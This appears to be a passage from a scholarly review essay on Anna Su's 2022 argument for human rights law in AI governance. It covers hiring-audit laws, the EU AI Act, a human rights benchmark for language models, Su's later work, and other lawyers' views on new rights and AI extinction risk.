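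A law can take some of these choices away from the company. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish a summary. The audit must compare selection rates between groups, so the employer in the example could not have left out the gap between men and women. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from only 18. An outsider can't tell whether the rest broke the law or decided that it didn't apply to them. The law also doesn't require the audit to show a good result.

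The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about customers. Ordinary private employers do not have to do one. Those that do must notify a regulator of the results, giving someone outside the organisation a chance to object. The EU has postponed this duty, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2027, so it is too early to know whether the assessments will be more than paperwork.

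Legislators may be co-opting human rights too. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) argue that EU law uses the language of rights as cover for rules whose real purpose is to manage risk and keep institutions stable. They base this on European history and a comparison of EU and US law in five areas, including privacy and labour. Their argument is largely about legislators' motives, which matter little to a person the rules protect. Those motives would matter more if an AI system badly harmed a few people but posed little risk to society as a whole.

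Researchers have also begun to test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on human rights law. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) built a pilot test from realistic scenarios about the right to water. Models have to identify the issue, recall the relevant rule, apply it and propose remedies. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored roughly 50 to 57 percent. On the closed questions, they did worst at detecting violations, one of the most basic tasks in human rights work.

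Newer models may well do better. But a high score would show only that a model can reason about human rights law, not that a company's product respects anyone's rights, and a company could easily blur the difference in a report. Given the pilot's results, it would also be unwise to let these models carry out impact assessments without a human rights lawyer checking their work.

Su concedes that this reliance on measurement can in some cases make human rights law "arguably as weak" as voluntary ethics codes. That seems right when a company commissions its own assessment and no court or regulator examines the result, but it is too pessimistic when the people affected can sue, as the Eritrean workers did.

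She also complains that the debate over assessments leaves out the question of whether some AI systems should exist at all. Human rights law is better equipped for this question than she suggests. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights quoted a 2020 report in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights said that authorities should generally refrain from recording people at assemblies. The High Commissioner also noted doubts about whether facial recognition at peaceful protests could ever be necessary and proportionate. A company usually commissions an impact assessment for a system it already wants to use, but a court applying the necessity test can conclude that nobody should use the system for the purpose in question.

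## How the article has been cited and how the argument has moved

### Citations

Su's article seems to have attracted little discussion. Web searches turn up very few works that cite it, though a citation database might list more.

The clearest example is the first footnote of Lane's survey of 99 AI laws, policies and guidelines. The survey appeared in *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* in October 2022, a few weeks before Su's article was formally published. Lane cites an article by Smuha and another by McGregor, Murray and Ng as examples of growing support for a human rights approach. She then warns readers about the approach's pitfalls and refers them to Su, without saying which pitfalls she means.

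Lane makes more use of Smuha, whom she cites to argue that human rights will not work as a framework for AI until people know how the law applies and how to enforce it. Victims need to know when they can claim a violation and where to take the claim. Governments need to know where their duties end when a public body uses a system that a company built, and companies need to know which standards to follow in their everyday work. Su has similar concerns, but the dates make it unlikely that Lane built her argument on Su's.

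The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, also lists Su's article in the bibliography of its Just Tech programme, with the abstract but no commentary. Just Tech names Su, a University of Toronto professor, as one of its contributors, so the listing is weak evidence that other researchers have used the article.

Nothing suggests that the article influenced any law. The EU's AI Act matches some of Su's recommendations, but the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before she published. The Council of Europe treaty resembles her meta-framework, but its negotiators could have taken the idea from many other sources. Su herself described an "explosion" of calls for algorithms that respect human rights.

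### Su's later work

Su has kept working on the subject and has become less sure that existing rights are enough. This change had already begun in 2022. Her article mentions digital constitutionalism only briefly, as a larger project that includes human rights law, but that year she gave a talk on it at a conference held by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre on technology and society at her university.

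A graduate fellow summarised the talk in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Anna Su explores digital constitutionalism and the futures of digital governance*. Su argued that a charter of digital rights would work best if it were international rather than modelled on a national constitution. She wanted lawyers to apply existing rights online and to recognise new rights specific to digital life. She also wanted the charter to serve as a code of conduct that spreads values such as equality and democracy, as well as giving courts something to enforce. Spain had published a Charter of Digital Rights in July 2021, and Facebook had created an Oversight Board as a form of self-regulation.

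Both additions fit poorly with the article's argument. Su claimed that the main advantage of human rights law was that courts and campaigners have spent years working out what its terms mean. A new right has no such history, so a company could interpret it almost as freely as it interprets "fairness" in its own code. A code of conduct that no court enforces also looks a lot like the voluntary ethics she criticised. Su admitted that the means of enforcing digital rights were limited, partly because of national borders. She still thought that a charter based on human rights, with bodies to monitor and regulate, would have some global legitimacy and was a worthwhile place to start.

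Su's interest was also shifting from governments to companies. At the end of a two-year fellowship, she told the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2023) that constitutional law mainly limits the state, but that technology companies now have great political and economic power. She wanted to develop theory to make sense of this, and to ask how far our understanding of human rights should change.

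Su's *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights* (July 2023) reviewed Elizabeth Renieris's book *Beyond Data*. Renieris argues that fifty years of data protection law have protected data and largely neglected people. For example, the tools that big technology companies have adopted to keep personal data confidential can also keep that data inside each company's own systems and so increase the company's power. Renieris wants lawmakers to return to the whole range of human rights, beyond privacy and free expression. Su found the diagnosis largely successful but thought the book gave too little detail about how the remedy would work in practice. In 2022 she had made the same complaint about supporters of human rights law.

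Su insisted that there is "no AI exceptionalism" for human rights, just as there is none in other areas of law. Tort law (which covers compensation for wrongs such as negligence), contract law and competition law all apply to companies and their AI products, so she saw no reason why the two human rights covenants would not apply too. This comparison overlooks the fact that tort and contract law bind companies directly, while the covenants bind states. A person injured by an AI product may be able to sue the manufacturer for negligence, but international law provides no court in which to sue the manufacturer under a covenant.

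Su ended the review with harder questions than any in her 2022 article. She asked who should own and control these companies and technologies, and whether a reading of human rights less focused on individual autonomy could deal with the inequalities built into the digital economy. She observed that privacy had become a popular cause in the same years as the rise of surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. This extends her earlier objection about structural change, because courts could enforce everyone's right to privacy and still leave the same few companies in charge. She did not answer the question about ownership, and thought that people could begin to answer such questions only once they had fully acknowledged the limits of human rights.

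Su (2025), in *Gender Equality, AI and the Future of Human Rights*, was more hopeful. She looked back at the work of Rebecca Cook, a legal scholar who used international human rights law to advance women's rights, and suggested that human rights could be "reimagined" to respond to new technologies. Cook helped bring gender into international law, so her career is some evidence that lawyers can extend existing rights to harms they once overlooked.

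According to EBSCO's database summary of the article, Su discusses biased algorithms and the use of technology to commit violence against women. She also lists the law's focus on states and the dominance of private technology companies among the challenges. In 2022 she had mentioned the focus on states only in passing and did not include it among her three main limits.

Her most recent article, *A Right to Reality* (Su 2025), departs furthest from the 2022 article. (The University of Toronto lists the new article as forthcoming in 2026.) Su now argues that the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and video, "cannot be fully articulated within any existing vocabulary". In 2022 she wrote that human rights law gave local and international campaigners "the necessary vocabulary and institutions", although she said it remained to be seen whether this was enough.

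A hypothetical case shows what might be missing. Someone circulates a fake video of a mayor announcing that an election has been postponed. The mayor could complain of damage to her reputation, and a voter who stayed home could invoke the right to vote. It is less obvious what right a viewer could invoke if he has seen so many fakes that he no longer believes genuine announcements. He has lost something important, but nobody has lied about him or stopped him from doing anything.

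Su turns to human dignity to identify interests like this. She calls identifying them a "worldmaking activity" because it helps people work out what kind of world they want to share with machines. This seems a reasonable way to find a harm that the law has missed, but it is less promising as a way to define one. In 2022 she complained that many ethics codes mentioned privacy and human dignity so generally that the words became "almost meaningless". Someone would still have to turn dignity into a rule that a court or regulator could apply, and until then a company could exploit the vagueness.

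Su still treats human rights law as useful but incomplete. In 2022 she focused mostly on what it could do for people under existing rights. Since then she has paid more attention to interests that those rights may not cover and to the power of companies that the law does not directly bind.

### Are existing rights enough?

Other lawyers disagree about how much needs to change. None of the writers discussed here presents their argument as a reply to Su, and Smuha wrote hers before Su's article appeared.

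Smuha defends existing human rights, for reasons summarized in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020). She answers the charge that these rights are too Western by pointing out that countries from around the world agreed to the Universal Declaration. This is a weak reply, since much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1948. Su gives a better answer, that courts in different places have since adapted the rights. To the charge that rights are too individualistic, Smuha replies that protecting individuals benefits society, because healthy and educated people are more able and willing to care about the common good. That may be true, but it does not address the gap in power between a person and a large company.

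Smuha is more convincing when she defends rights for being abstract. A broad principle can cover a technology that nobody foresaw, and courts gradually produce more definite rules as they apply it. A detailed rule gives clearer guidance but may fail when the technology changes. Even so, she thinks human rights can give AI governance a direction but not a whole system. Lawyers and engineers would need to understand each other's work well enough to fill in the rest.

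Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University, is less willing to leave this work to the courts. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) accepts that existing rights to equality and privacy already apply to AI. But he thinks judges and expert committees can stretch old treaties only so far before they overload rights created for other purposes. Most international documents on AI are either very general or very technical, and the technical ones rarely use the language of human rights. He wants an "international AI bill of human rights" that falls between the two.

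In the case of the invented hiring tool from earlier, a general principle forbids the employer to discriminate, and a technical standard might specify how to test the tool. A rule at the level Shany has in mind could give rejected applicants a right to an explanation or to a decision by a person, though this is an illustration, not a provision he proposes. The areas he examines include access to AI, manipulation and human decision-making.

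Shany knows that many human rights advocates dislike creating new rights because they fear "rights inflation" and worry that admitting to a gap in the law could help governments and companies that want to avoid their duties. He points out that the law has adapted before, as when the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022. For now he recommends non-binding rules, which would be easier to agree on but share the main weakness of the ethics codes. They might still help outsiders criticise a company, because he found that some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies. Shany raised the question at a seminar in Singapore in January 2026, according to the NUS Faculty of Law's *Do we need a new International AI Bill of Human Rights?* (2026).

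A new list of rights may not help if AI undermines the assumptions behind all of them. Sue Anne Teo's *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* (2025) examines how AI challenges human rights law's assumption that people are individuals who live in a society, not in isolation. Teo has also borrowed the term "slow violence" from writing on environmental justice to describe harm that builds up gradually, as people affected by AI become less able to understand what has happened to them or hold anyone to account, and as the reasons for protecting rights such as privacy and freedom of thought begin to weaken. Teo doubts that even a broad idea of human dignity can deal with these problems, which puts her at odds with Su's most recent article.

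The *Glukhin* case supports part of this, because Glukhin could not prove that the Moscow police had used facial recognition to find him. But the European Court inferred it from the circumstances, so judges can sometimes make up for a victim's lack of proof. This is much harder when a person never learns that an AI system was involved and so has no reason to go to court.

### Europe as a model, and the right to life

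Su suggested in 2022 that the EU's AI Act might become a template for other countries. Mei and Sag, who argue that EU law uses the language of rights as cover for managing risk, would advise those countries to be careful. They mainly criticize the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose book *Digital Empires* (2023) describes the European approach as centred on people and their fundamental rights. Mei and Sag think this description gives EU rules unearned authority, because it implies that any country that regulates differently cares less about rights. They trace the rules instead to Europe's long effort to keep peace and stability among many separate states.

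Mei and Sag argue only that Europe's supporters should have to show with evidence that its rules would work elsewhere, not that the American approach is better. That is a fair demand whatever the EU's motives were, but it has limited bearing on Su's main argument because it concerns EU law and not the international treaties. A country could reject the AI Act and still have duties under the covenants it has ratified.

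Other lawyers apply those duties to human extinction, a risk Su left out. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause extinction. Under the right to life, a state must take steps to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. Their argument combines this duty with the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but most of those who warn about it say that nobody can rule it out, so Druzin and his colleagues conclude that states must act now.

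To show that the concern is serious, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could lead to a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Their legal argument is weaker. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, but acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. A government could accept the principle and claim that funding safety research was enough to satisfy it.

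Their argument does show that Su defined her subject too narrowly when she set AI safety aside as a technical question. If the right to life requires states to regulate the development of dangerous systems, then how companies build AI is also a matter for human rights law. But no international body could easily make a powerful state comply, especially one that believed its rivals would keep developing such systems.
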